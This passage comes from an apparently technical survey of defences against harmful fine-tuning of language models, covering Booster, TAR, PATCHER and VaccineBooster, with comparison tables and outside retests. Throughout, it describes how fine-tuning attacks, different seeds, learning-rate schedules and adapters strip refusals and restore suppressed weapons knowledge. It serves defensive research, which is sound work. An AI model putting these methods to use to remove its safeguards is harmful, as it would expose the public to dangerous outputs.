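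Each update takes three forward and backward passes. The exact gradient of the penalty would also require second derivatives, which take a great deal of computation for a large model, so Booster leaves them out.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and a harmful loss of w², with w = 3 and α = 1. The simulated step moves w to 2, and the loss falls from 9 to 4, a drop of 5. The gradients of the harmful loss before and after the step are 6 and 4. Their difference, 2, is positive, so the optimiser lowers w. At w = 2, the same simulated step would lower the loss by only 3, so the penalty is smaller there. But the harmful loss is smaller too, so in this example the penalty alone would make harmful answers more likely. The safety loss has to prevent this by keeping refusals probable.

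For small steps, the fall in harmful loss is roughly α times the length of g, so Booster searches for weights where the harmful loss is flat. Under the theory behind RepNoise, gradients on harmful text should instead be large. *Antibody* starts explicitly from flatness and derives the same update as Booster, except that λ changes at every step. λ is zero when the safety gradient already flattens the harmful loss fast enough, and otherwise just large enough to make up the difference.

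Flatness may slow an attacker less than the formula suggests. AdamW, a standard optimiser, rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so if all the data are harmful, small gradients can still produce steps of normal size. Small harmful gradients do help the defence when most of the upload is harmless, because the harmless examples outweigh them.

Huang and colleagues tested Booster in the fine-tuning service setting. They used 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful answers from an enriched version of BeaverTails, and attacked with different examples from the same source, so the tests measure in-domain generalisation. They report average harmful scores up to 17.26% lower than with Vaccine and 20.08% lower than with RepNoise, at about the same accuracy on the customer's task.

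### TAR: attacks of 64 steps

An attacker who holds the weights will take far more than one step. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed for this setting, simulates attacks of 64 steps. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning, and tries to make that safeguard harder to remove:

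$$\min_{w}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(w))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(w)$$

In each round, TAR samples one or more attacks that differ in their data and settings, runs each from the current weights, and measures the tamper-resistance loss L_TR on the attacked model. Computing a gradient back through 64 training steps would be impractical, so TAR treats the attacked weights as the current weights plus a constant. It then computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the current ones. The second term, L_retain, preserves general ability. It combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty on how far the hidden states on that text move from those of the starting model.

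The results depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. When it was set to maximise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make the loss spike in the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Booster's penalty covers only the first step, so it could not detect such a recovery. Tamirisa and colleagues got much better results by maximising *entropy*, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. This eventually held the attacker back at all 64 steps. For refusals, they used a loss that makes the refusal more probable relative to the harmful answer.

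TAR was tested mainly on removing weapons-related knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares TAR with the unlearning method RMU by the percentage of WMDP questions answered correctly, where guessing scores 25%. The last two columns give accuracy on a general knowledge test that excludes the related subjects.

| Subject | Original model | RMU before attacks | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General test, original | General test, TAR |
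|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The attacks restored most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed but very little of what TAR had suppressed. However, TAR lowered scores on the general test by an average of 10.6 points, a large loss for a model meant for practical use. The figures after attacks are averages over all the attacks, whereas a real attacker needs only one that works. TAR was less reliable against low-rank adapters and against some learning rates it had not trained on.

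Protecting refusals proved much harder. Averaged across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 72.5% of the time on the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 63.9% on the TAR version. The rate for RepNoise was 74.5%, but on a different model, Llama-2-7B, so the comparison is rough. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Two methods from 2025 generate the weight change differently. AntiDote, by Debdeep Sanyal and colleagues, trains a second network that takes the model's hidden states as input and produces a low-rank adapter that makes the model harmful. The model learns to stay safe with the adapter attached. The two networks train in alternation so that the attack keeps adapting to the defence. Vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA) groups the safety examples by how easily fine-tuning makes the model forget them. It perturbs the weights during safety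 training and samples more often from whichever group the model does worse on, so that the easy examples don't dominate.

### PATCHER: one long attack, used a thousand times

TAR runs new attacks for every update of the defended model, which limits how long each attack can be. PATCHER, introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), reuses the result of one longer attack. With its main settings, PATCHER repeats the following loop during training.

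1. The program copies the current weights w₀ and fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps, which gives w_att.
2. It subtracts one from the other. The difference, Δw = w_att − w₀, is the *attack vector*, and it has one entry for every weight in the model.
3. For the next 1,000 updates, it computes the loss on refusals at the current weights w and at the displaced weights w + Δw, and changes w to lower the average of the two:

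$$L=\tfrac12\,L_{\text{safe}}(w)+\tfrac12\,L_{\text{safe}}(w+\Delta w)$$

Suppose a model has two weights, which start at (1, 2) and move to (1.3, 1.6) under the simulated attack. The attack vector is then (0.3, −0.4). If the defended weights are (1.1, 2.1) some updates later, the program adds the old vector to them instead of running a new attack, and trains the model to refuse at (1.4, 1.7).

PATCHER is perturb-then-train applied to the weights instead of the hidden states. Unlike Booster, it has no term for the loss on harmful answers and only trains the model to keep refusals probable after the weights are displaced. The developers were surprised that the trained model still learned more slowly when they fine-tuned it on harmful answers. The model became more resistant when the loss at the displaced weights made up more than half of the total loss, but when it made up the entire loss,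 training became unstable and the model could become incoherent.

Reuse reduces the compute needed for long attacks. PATCHER runs 0.3 attack steps per defence update, while TAR runs at least 64. Training with PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training, 1.33 for Vaccine and 3.32 for Booster. Running the attacks in parallel on separate processors cut PATCHER's time to 1.55 hours but roughly doubled the total memory used.

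A reused vector becomes outdated as the defended weights change. Replacing it every 200 updates instead of every 1,000 lowered the success rate of harmful requests on AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, from 18.2% to 8.8%. More frequent replacement also requires more simulated attacks.

### Why longer simulated attacks should help

PATCHER's developers also analyse how wrong the defender's gradient can be. Ideally, the defender would follow the gradient of the safety loss after the real attack, but uses the gradient after a simulated one instead. For plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η, the relative error σ satisfies approximately

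$$\sigma\ \le\ \eta\big(M_{\text{harm}}\,T_{\text{real}}+M_{\text{safe}}\,G\,(T_{\text{real}}-T_{\text{sim}})\big)$$

T_real and T_sim are the numbers of steps in the real and simulated attacks, with T_sim no larger than T_real. The two M's measure how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safety losses can change, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safety gradient. The first term comes from treating the attack as a constant displacement, as TAR also does, and no choice of T_sim removes it. The second term shrinks as T_sim increases and is zero when T_sim equals T_real.

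The formula correctly predicts that longer simulated attacks give better protection, but it doesn't explain the size of the effect. Against a real attack of 2,000 steps, going from one simulated step to 300 reduces the second term by only 15%. In the experiments, simulated attacks of up to 50 steps did not protect the model well, protection improved quickly between 50 and 300 steps, and longer attacks added less. The two results are compatible because the formula gives an upper limit on the error, which can fall slowly while the real error falls fast, but the experiments are the better argument for simulating long attacks. An attacker can still train for longer than the developer simulated. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences erode under continued training, and a later section covers retests of this kind.

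### Results when the attacker trains every weight

Most earlier tests of Vaccine and Booster attacked with low-rank adapters. The PATCHER experiments used full fine-tuning, for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 800 school mathematics problems. The models started with no safety training and were taught to follow instructions before each defence was applied. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after the attack, averaged over three sets of prompts. The PATCHER paper criticises RepNoise for being sensitive to its settings but does not include it in the comparison.

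| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 51.1 | 54.4 | 76.8 |
| Vaccine | 64.3 | 60.4 | 80.8 |
| Booster | 54.9 | 53.4 | 76.8 |
| TAR | 88.1 | 88.1 | 73.9 |
| PATCHER | 20.9 | 28.2 | 46.0 |

Vaccine did worse than ordinary safety training on all three models, and Booster did about as well as ordinary training. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain Vaccine's result, since the developers tried eight perturbation bounds between 0.1 and 200 and chose the best, 20. Since Booster simulates the attack on the weights, doing so was not enough to help. The length of the simulated attack seems to matter more.

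TAR's results are harder to interpret. In an earlier version of the paper, attempts to train a TAR model all failed, producing models that repeated a single word in answer to every prompt. The later results use TAR's official code to train the two Qwen models and, for Llama, a checkpoint released by TAR's developers. Scores so far above those of ordinary training may be due more to a recipe that doesn't transfer to these models than to a weakness of the method.

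PATCHER's advantage over ordinary training also shrank as the attacker's data became less similar to BeaverTails. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack success rate was 30 points lower with PATCHER than with ordinary training when the attacker used BeaverTails, 21 points lower with PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset, and 9 points lower with Toxic-DPO, which comes from a different source. PATCHER also performed poorly when all the attacker's data were harmful.

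The main test also favoured PATCHER by using the same learning rate, optimiser and batch size for the simulated and real attacks. The developers then changed the real attack, again testing on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives average success rates, and the figures below the first row appear to come from single runs.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 51.1 | 64.3 | 54.9 | 20.9 |
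| Learning rate doubled | 57.3 | 64.9 | 58.3 | 44.7 |
| Learning rate five times higher | 79.9 | 68.3 | 82.4 | 64.4 |
| Different optimiser (RMSProp) | 55.7 | 63.5 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| Alpaca instead of mathematics | 48.8 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 42.8 |
| Preference training first | 40.7 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 42.1 |

Doubling the learning rate more than doubled the attack's success against PATCHER. In the last row, the attacker first trains the model to prefer harmful answers over its own refusals. PATCHER did slightly worse than ordinary training against this attack. PATCHER's developers suggest simulating several kinds of attack, which TAR already does.

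The scoring raises a more basic doubt. Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only fives counted as successful attacks. Four other models then rated the answers from the BeaverTails attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B. With these judges, the success rate was 13.5% to 21.6% after ordinary training and 10.2% to 16.9% after PATCHER. PATCHER was still ahead with every judge, but only by 3 to 6 points, compared with 30 under Qwen3-Max. Stricter judges would lower all the figures, but it is unclear why the one for ordinary training fell so much more, and the paper doesn't discuss it. One student also labelled 650 answers by hand and agreed with 78% of Qwen3-Max's "harmful" verdicts, which gives the main results some support but doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

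Vaccine and Booster did much worse than ordinary training with all four of the other judges, so the evidence that they fail against full fine-tuning is stronger than the evidence that PATCHER succeeds.

In tests with low-rank adapters, Booster made it harder for customers to teach the model a new task. After fine-tuning at rank 32 and the usual learning rate, the model solved 16.0% of the mathematics problems with ordinary safety training, 8.0% with Booster, 16.6% with PATCHER and 29.1% with Vaccine. The PATCHER paper suggests that training a model to tolerate weight changes makes small, low-rank updates too weak to teach it new tasks. This explanation fits Booster's result but not PATCHER's, since the model trained with PATCHER scored about the same as the one with ordinary safety training.

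### Perturbing hidden states and weights together

Vaccine and Booster act on different parts of the model, and Huang and colleagues had pointed out that a developer could combine them. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* with VaccineBooster. At each step, VaccineBooster computes the safety gradient with Vaccine's two passes, adds Booster's penalty term and updates the weights, which takes four forward and backward passes in total.

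The hybrid doesn't use Vaccine's formula exactly. Vaccine divides one bound ρ among all the layers, but VaccineBooster normalises each layer's gradient separately:

$$\delta_l=\rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}$$

Every layer therefore gets a perturbation of length ρ, however small its gradient. With ρ = 2 and the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, the combined length is 2 × √32, or about 11.3, compared with 2 in Vaccine. The version of Vaccine that Akram and colleagues tested on its own appears to use the same rule, so its results don't apply to the original method at ρ = 2.

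They safety-trained Llama-2-7B with each method and then fine-tuned each resulting model on 500 harmful examples with no harmless data. OpenAI's moderation system scored the answers to ten harmful prompts from 0 to 1, where lower is safer. Before the attack, all the models refused every prompt.

| Method | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 20% | 0.315 |
| Hybrid, second run | 40% | 0.329 |
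| Vaccine alone | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster alone | 50% | 0.401 |

Akram and colleagues tentatively interpret these results as a trade-off in which perturbing hidden states makes the content of answers safer and perturbing weights preserves refusals. The data are too few to support a stronger claim. The model trained with Booster refused five of ten prompts (50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 76%). The hybrid produced two refusals in its first run and four in its second, and even the difference between five and two could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The group estimates that it would take about 40 prompts per method to detect a difference between 50% and 20%, and several hundred to detect one between 50% and 40%.

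The moderation scores look somewhat steadier, since the two hybrid runs differed by only 0.014 and both scored lower than either method alone. But two runs are little evidence of how much the score normally varies, and each of the other methods had only one. A low moderation score can also come from a useless answer. The experiment didn't test whether the model could still do anything useful, and a perturbation this large might well have damaged it. When Akram and colleagues varied ρ, the score stayed between 0.329 and 0.352 for values from 0.5 to 2 and dropped to 0.221 only at 4, where the combined perturbation has a length of about 22.6.

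The refusal result is also hard to interpret because Booster may hardly have been active. Akram and colleagues set λ, the weight on Booster's penalty, to 0.001, while PATCHER used 10 for its own Booster runs after a search. The simulated step was longer here (0.1 instead of 0.02), which makes up for a small part of the difference. With so low a λ, Booster alone could be almost the same as ordinary safety training, and the 50% could be what a model with no special defence would have scored. In the hybrid, refusals stayed between 30% and 40% as λ varied from 0.0001 to 0.1, which is consistent with the penalty having little effect. The experiment did not include a model with only ordinary safety training, which would have shown whether Booster made a difference.

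## How the methods compare: place, layers, perturbation, target and attacker

VaccineBooster and Vaccine both use the symbol ρ, but VaccineBooster's perturbations are more than five times as long in total, so methods with the same stated settings can differ a great deal. The table lists the main methods with their usual settings. In the last column, a *customer* uploads data to a fine-tuning service, a *weight holder* trains a released model without oversight, and a *prompter* can only write prompts. LAT stands for latent adversarial training.

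| Method | Where it acts | Layers | Perturbation and size | Training target | Data | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Hidden states, after attention | All | One gradient step; ρ = 2 across all layers | Refusals | Harmful prompts with refusals | Customer |
| T-Vaccine | Hidden states | Eight per step, drawn by gradient size on harmful answers | One gradient step; ρ = 3 across the eight | Refusals | As Vaccine, plus 200 harmful answers | Customer |
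| RepNoise | Hidden states of harmful answers, after the feed-forward part | All | Pull towards Gaussian noise; no bound | Refusals, noise-like hidden states, improbable harmful answers | 10,000 harmful prompts with both kinds of answer | Weight holder |
| Circuit breakers | Hidden states of harmful text | 10 and 20 | Push to right angles with the original; no bound | Altered hidden states on harmful text only | Harmful and harmless text | Prompter |
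| Untargeted LAT | Hidden states | One, found by trial | Several gradient steps; ε found by trial | Good answers | Good answers | Prompter |
| Targeted LAT | Hidden states of the prompt | Four, evenly spaced | Several gradient steps towards a harmful answer; separate ε per layer | Refusals, improbable harmful answers | Harmful prompts with both kinds of answer, harmless conversations | Prompter |
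| CAT and CAPO | Input embeddings | Before the first | Ten gradient steps; 5–10% of average embedding length | Refusals, improbable harmful answers | As targeted LAT (CAPO needs no conversations) | Prompter |
| ReFAT | Hidden states of the request | Last three quarters | Removal of the refusal direction; no bound | Refusals and helpful answers | Harmful requests with refusals, harmless ones with answers | Prompter |
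| DeepRefusal | Hidden states of request and answer | Random, each with probability 0.5 | Removal of the refusal direction; no bound | Refusals, even after a harmful opening | Harmful requests with refusals and harmful openings, harmless requests | Prompter |
| Preventative steering | Hidden states, during the customer's training | One or all | Trait vector times α | The customer's own answers | A description of the trait | Customer |
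| Booster | Weights | All | One harmful gradient step of length α | Refusals, little progress for the attacker | Refusals and harmful answers | Customer |
| TAR | Weights | All | Simulated attacks of 64 steps | High entropy or refusals after the attack | Harmful and harmless text | Weight holder |
| PATCHER | Weights | All | Result of a 300-step attack, reused for 1,000 updates | Refusals before and after the attack | Refusals and harmful answers | Weight holder |
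| VaccineBooster | Hidden states and weights | All | ρ for each layer, plus one harmful weight step | As Booster | As Booster | Customer |

### What the differences change in practice

The exact point within a layer matters less for methods that add a vector than for RepNoise, which reshapes a module's output. Vaccine adds its vector to the attention module's output, and LAT adds its vector directly to the residual stream. The transformer adds the attention output to that stream, so both vectors reach it in the same way. For RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues tried several points, including the attention output, and got the best results with the point after the feed-forward part.

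The choice of tokens probably matters more. Fine-tuning changes how a model processes its own answer as well as the prompt, but targeted LAT and ReFAT perturb hidden states only in the prompt. Of the methods that remove the refusal direction, only DeepRefusal perturbs both the prompt and the answer.

Most rules for choosing layers come from trial and error, so a developer may have to repeat the search for each new model. Within one paper, Sheshadri and colleagues used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 against jailbreaks, layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 against backdoors, and a single layer for unlearning with RMU. T-Vaccine's gradient score does adapt to the model automatically, though its clearest benefit is saving memory.

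Perturbation bounds don't transfer between methods or models. A vector of length 2 is a large change to a hidden state of length 10 but a small one to a hidden state of length 200. CAT and CAPO avoid this problem by setting their bound relative to the average embedding. Casper and colleagues tried something similar with LAT, scaling distance by how much each entry of the hidden state normally varies, but saw no clear difference in results. They also clipped the perturbed values to the range found in the current batch, to keep the search away from hidden states the model never uses. Vaccine's formula has no such limit, so training with a large ρ may spend time on states that no fine-tuned model would reach.

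The training target affects whether the immunised model is useful before anyone fine-tunes it. Vaccine trains the model only on refusals, and Huang and colleagues judge its usefulness mainly after the customer's training. Before that training, the model labelled 17.6% of film reviews correctly, where guessing would score 50%, and solved 2.2% of mathematics problems. It had probably not learned the required answer format, and Huang and colleagues give no comparable figures for a model with ordinary safety training. This is acceptable for a fine-tuning service, because the model learns the task from the customer's data. A developer releasing a general assistant would also need to train it on harmless examples.

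Paired data are relatively easy to get because other models can write them. Rosati and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat write refusals to BeaverTails questions and checked them with a classifier, which left 18,106 usable pairs. Sheshadri and colleagues used one model to write the harmful requests, a second to write the harmful answers and a third to write the refusals. Covering the attacker's subject matter is harder, as RepNoise's failure on HEX-PHI showed.

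Differences in the last column make many comparisons unfair. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* argues that whether methods are comparable depends on the assumptions about what attackers and defenders can do. Six of the fourteen rows concern prompts, and the methods in those rows were not designed to resist fine-tuning.

The assumed attacker can also reflect how a method was tested more than how it works. Vaccine changes nothing after the alignment stage, so a developer could apply it before releasing weights, although Rosati and colleagues describe it as relying on a provider who keeps control of fine-tuning. The evidence for Vaccine does depend on that control, because it comes from attacks with a low learning rate and mostly harmless data.

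The survey also lists attackers who distribute adapters, which the table leaves out. They matter for any defence that offers only weak resistance, because once one person has run the extra training steps and shared the resulting adapter, everyone else can load it without any training.

### Four templates for fifteen defences

*A Few Steps Further* sorts defences by the formula they minimise. It first distinguishes two aims. *Anchoring* tries to stop harmful training from making progress. *Self-destruction* lets it succeed but ruins the model's general ability along the way, so the attacker ends up with nothing useful. The paper then reduces the training objectives of fifteen defences to four templates. With L_align for the combined loss on refusals and ordinary tasks, L_cap for the loss on ordinary tasks alone, and L_harm for the loss on harmful answers, they are

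$$\begin{aligned}
\text{robust basin:}\quad & \max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{\text{align}}(w+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{cap}}(w)\\
\text{information removal:}\quad & L_{\text{align}}(w)-\beta L_{\text{harm}}(w)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(w)\\
\text{look-ahead:}\quad & L_{\text{align}}(w)+\lambda R(w'),\quad w'=\text{SimAttack}(w)\\
\text{coupling trap:}\quad & L_{\text{align}}(w)+L_{\text{couple}}(w)
\end{aligned}$$

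The robust basin keeps the model safe under every change δ in an allowed set Δ. Information removal makes harmful answers improbable and adds a term, R_purge, that removes structure from the hidden states on harmful text. Look-ahead simulates an attack and uses R to impose some property on the attacked weights w′. The coupling trap does not simulate an attack, but makes progress on harmful data reduce the model's general ability.

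The next table splits each group by whether the method acts on hidden states.

| Template | Methods that act on hidden states | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Vaccine, T-Vaccine | VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | RepNoise, KT-IPA (first stage) | – |
| Look-ahead | – | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, CTRAP, KT-IPA (second stage) |
| Coupling trap | – | SEAM, SDD |

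Several of these methods have not been described yet. SAM-unlearning applies sharpness-aware minimisation to unlearning. LoX enlarges the main directions of the weight change that safety training produced, and needs no further training. MLAC, from 2023, is a forerunner of TAR. KT-IPA sends hidden states on harmful prompts to random targets and then trains against simulated attacks. SEAM trains the gradients on harmful and ordinary data to point in opposite directions. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text. CTRAP, SEAM and SDD aim at self-destruction, and the other twelve methods aim at anchoring.

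Grouping the methods by whether they act on hidden states or weights would put Vaccine with RepNoise and VAA with Booster. The templates instead put Vaccine with VAA, because both train a model to withstand a bounded change. They also share a weakness, since neither is designed to protect the model once an attacker moves it beyond that bound. But the grouping hides a difference, because the template writes every change as w + δ, as if both methods altered the weights. VAA does perturb the weights, as an attacker would, while Vaccine adds vectors to the hidden states to stand in for a weight change.

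The border between the robust basin and look-ahead is also blurred, because a single gradient step on the weights can count as either a bounded change or a very short attack. *A Few Steps Further* lists AntiDote under the robust basin in its tables but discusses it under look-ahead, and it connects Antibody with both. It might be more useful to divide the methods by the loss that guides the change. VAA uses the model's loss on its own safety data and moves the weights to where the model does worse on that data, while Booster and TAR use the attacker's loss on harmful answers.

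Vaccine's published objective contains only harmful prompts with safe answers, so it is an exception to the paper's claim that every defence it surveys includes a loss on ordinary tasks. The templates rest partly on this claim, which the paper justifies by saying that a model trained without such a loss would be useless.

LAT, ReFAT and PATCHER are not among the fifteen methods. Untargeted LAT fits the robust-basin template. Targeted LAT falls between two templates because it uses a bounded change but chooses that change according to the attacker's goal. ReFAT replaces the search over Δ with one known change, and PATCHER fits the look-ahead template but uses a longer attack. Preventative steering fits none of the templates because it acts during the customer's training, and the paper considers only what a developer can do before release.

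### From hidden-state robustness to weight robustness

Vaccine and related methods depend on the assumption that a model which tolerates shifts in its hidden states will also tolerate fine-tuning. Akram and colleagues make this assumption explicit when they say that training with added vectors keeps the model safe in a neighbourhood around its current hidden states, "exactly the neighborhood that a later harmful fine-tuning step would explore".

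As explained in the case for Vaccine, a fine-tuned module behaves on any given input exactly like the original module with a vector added to its output. So if a model refuses a prompt under every set of added vectors within the bound, it also refuses that prompt after any fine-tuning whose equivalent vectors stay within the bound.

The requirement is stricter than it needs to be, because no single weight change can produce every combination of shifts that a perturbation search can. Huang and colleagues plotted the hidden states of their safety data in two dimensions and reported that they drifted in a specific direction when the share of harmful data was high. Such plots distort distances, so this is weak evidence that real drift is more uniform than the perturbations used in training. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest looking for universal perturbations, which work across many examples. These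 would probably resemble a weight change more closely.

The argument fails in practice mainly because fine-tuning need not stay within the bound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bound is 2 and fine-tuning changes one weight matrix by a ΔW of norm 0.1, meaning that ΔW can stretch a vector to at most 0.1 times its length. If the input has length 50, the output can shift by 5, which exceeds the bound. The norm would have to stay below 0.04 to guarantee a shift within the bound. If 32 layers shared the bound equally, as they might in Vaccine, each could shift by only 0.35, and the norm of each weight change would have to stay below about 0.007.

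A shift beyond the bound may be harmless, depending on its direction. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a random vector of length 5 typically extends only about 0.08 along any one chosen direction, so it would barely move the model towards compliance. But each step of harmful fine-tuning changes the weights to make harmful answers more probable, so more of the shift is likely to lie in a dangerous direction than if it were random.

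The attacker can also retrain the later layers that learned to cope with the perturbation. In Vaccine, a change to a later layer counts as another added vector and uses up part of the same bound. Methods that perturb only some layers leave more of these changes uncovered. Untargeted LAT at layer 4 of 32 doesn't train the model against changes to the 28 layers above. Targeted LAT covers more, but its highest perturbation is at layer 30. Changing the last layers alone can be enough for an attack, as Lu and colleagues found when their drift penalty failed at that layer.

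Finally, the search uses only the current weights. Once an attacker has trained for a while, the gradient is different and the model may have weak points that did not appear during immunisation. DeepRefusal had a similar problem on Llama-2, where re-estimating the refusal direction from the trained model and removing it still often worked. TAR and PATCHER address this by computing gradients at weights that an attack has already changed.

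The assumption is therefore reasonable for short, gentle fine-tuning but gives no guarantee against a long attack, which is consistent with Vaccine's advantage shrinking as the amount of harmful data increased. Researchers could find the limit fairly simply by fine-tuning an immunised model on harmful data, giving the old and new versions of each module the same input, and comparing the difference in their outputs with ρ. The total drift that Huang and colleagues measured can't be used for this, because it includes shifts from earlier layers that the original weights amplified.

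### Why RepNoise and Vaccine trade places

In tests by Rosati and colleagues, RepNoise did far better than Vaccine. It withstood all six of their main attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat, while Vaccine gave almost no protection against five of them. On the toxic-text task, Vaccine scored 0.46, 0.70 and 0.72 at the three learning rates, about the same as no defence.

*Targeted Vaccine* reports a slightly lower harmful score for Vaccine than for RepNoise, 27.95 against 31.10, averaged over five shares of harmful data. But the order depends on the customer's task. RepNoise did better on news topics (19.76 against 27.54) and slightly worse on mathematics (36.93 against 34.33). Over all three tasks, RepNoise was narrowly ahead, with an average of 27.75 against 28.54. Both methods averaged 64.13% accuracy on those tasks.

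With about 500 test prompts, only two of the gaps between the methods in that paper are more than twice the sampling error: RepNoise's lead on news topics and Vaccine's 6.6-point lead on the small Gemma model. Vaccine was ahead at all five shares of harmful data, but these are not five independent wins. Each series of attacks presumably started from the same immunised model, so one unlucky RepNoise run would affect all five figures. The disagreement is therefore over whether RepNoise has a huge lead or roughly ties with Vaccine.

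The two papers tested very different situations.

| | Rosati and colleagues | *Targeted Vaccine* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-2-7B-chat, with Meta's safety training | Llama-2-7B, without it |
| Data for RepNoise | 10,000 pairs, one pass | 2,000 refusals and apparently 200 harmful answers, 20 passes |
| Attack data | 1,000 or 10,000 examples, all harmful, one pass | 1,000 examples, up to 40% harmful, 20 passes |
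| Attack learning rate | 0.00003 to 0.00008 | 0.00001 |
| Score | Average rating by a classifier | Percentage of unsafe answers |

The conditions in *Targeted Vaccine* were bad for RepNoise. In its developers' own tests, RepNoise failed to protect the plain Llama-2-7B, lost most of its effect with 2,500 pairs instead of 10,000, and collapsed after a second pass through the data. *Targeted Vaccine* also copied the weights of RepNoise's loss terms from the original paper, where the developers had chosen them for the chat model, although a method this sensitive would need a new search for those weights.

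Vaccine was at a disadvantage in the other paper. Rosati and colleagues chose attacks strong enough to break a chat model. When they tested a range of learning rates, the rate used in *Targeted Vaccine*, 0.00001, left even the undefended model with a rating of only 0.03. Vaccine's developers designed it for mostly harmless uploads, not for training on thousands of harmful examples at several times that rate. Rosati and colleagues also tried only two bounds, 1 and 10, with an implementation from Ben Rank, who was not one of Vaccine's developers. But poor tuning probably doesn't explain such a large gap, because the two bounds gave nearly the same results. The overlap between RepNoise's training data and the attack data doesn't explain it either, because RepNoise also resisted attacks with separate examples.

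The results are therefore compatible. RepNoise is much stronger against all-harmful training of a chat model when its developers have tuned it for that model and kind of data. Neither method has a clear advantage with little harmful data for immunisation, a plain starting model and a mild attack. To find out which difference matters most, researchers would have to test both methods on both starting models and under both kinds of attack, with a separate search for settings each time. *A Few Steps Further* doesn't make this comparison, because its experiments include Vaccine but no method from the information-removal group.

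## Tests by other researchers: longer training, changed settings and other kinds of tampering

Most of the results so far come from each method's own developers, who chose the attack as well as the defence. Other researchers have since attacked many of the same defences with new random seeds, more training and other kinds of *tampering*, and the defences did much worse. Tampering means any change to a model's weights or hidden states. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review led by Stephen Casper, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but that outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

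### Repeating the attacks on RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested RepNoise and TAR on the models that their developers had released. They mostly used attacks that the developers had claimed these defences could withstand, and they asked both groups of developers to confirm that the reimplementations were correct.

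Qi and colleagues' smallest change was to shuffle the attacker's data, and they ran each attack five times. The RepNoise developers' attack program had always presented the examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. The published ratings fell within the range that Qi and colleagues got. But at the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-chat.

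RepNoise's success already depended on the random seed used for immunisation. The attacker's seed is a bigger problem, because the attacker can keep the best of several runs. One pass through 10,000 harmful examples takes 26 minutes, so five such runs would take a little over two hours.

TAR had the same weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks of 1,000 steps failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on dangerous biology questions to about 45%. With five seeds for each attack, the best run of each exceeded 60% accuracy. The original model, before TAR removed any knowledge, scored about 70%.

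Qi and colleagues also replaced the RepNoise developers' attack program with a widely used one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The attacks then succeeded more consistently and left the RepNoise model as vulnerable as the undefended one. One reason may be that the original program mistakenly trained the model to predict the prompts and the filler tokens between texts as well as the harmful answers, which would have weakened the attack.

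Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test questions, which Rosati and colleagues had meant to be new to the model, appeared in the data for immunisation and attack. It is hard to say whether this favoured the defence or the attack, since both had trained on the same questions. Qi and colleagues kept the flawed test set for their main retest, so their ratings are comparable with the published ones.

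They also worked out why some attacks on TAR had failed. In the first few steps of those attacks, the gradients grew very large and the attacker's loss rose sharply, which probably damaged the model. When they used a learning-rate schedule with a gentler start, the spike largely disappeared and the attack always recovered most of the biology knowledge. TAR's developers had changed its training target after an early version produced a similar spike, but this evidently did not fix the problem.

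The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined made this harder to see by averaging results over 28 attacks, 20 of which trained on the same biology texts with different settings. Only two used low-rank adapters, and those largely broke the defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 26 attacks leave the model's score at 30% and two raise it to 60%. The average is about 32%, which hides the two attacks that work.

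In that version, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps, but in the abstract published at a 2025 conference they claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

### Recovering knowledge with harmless data

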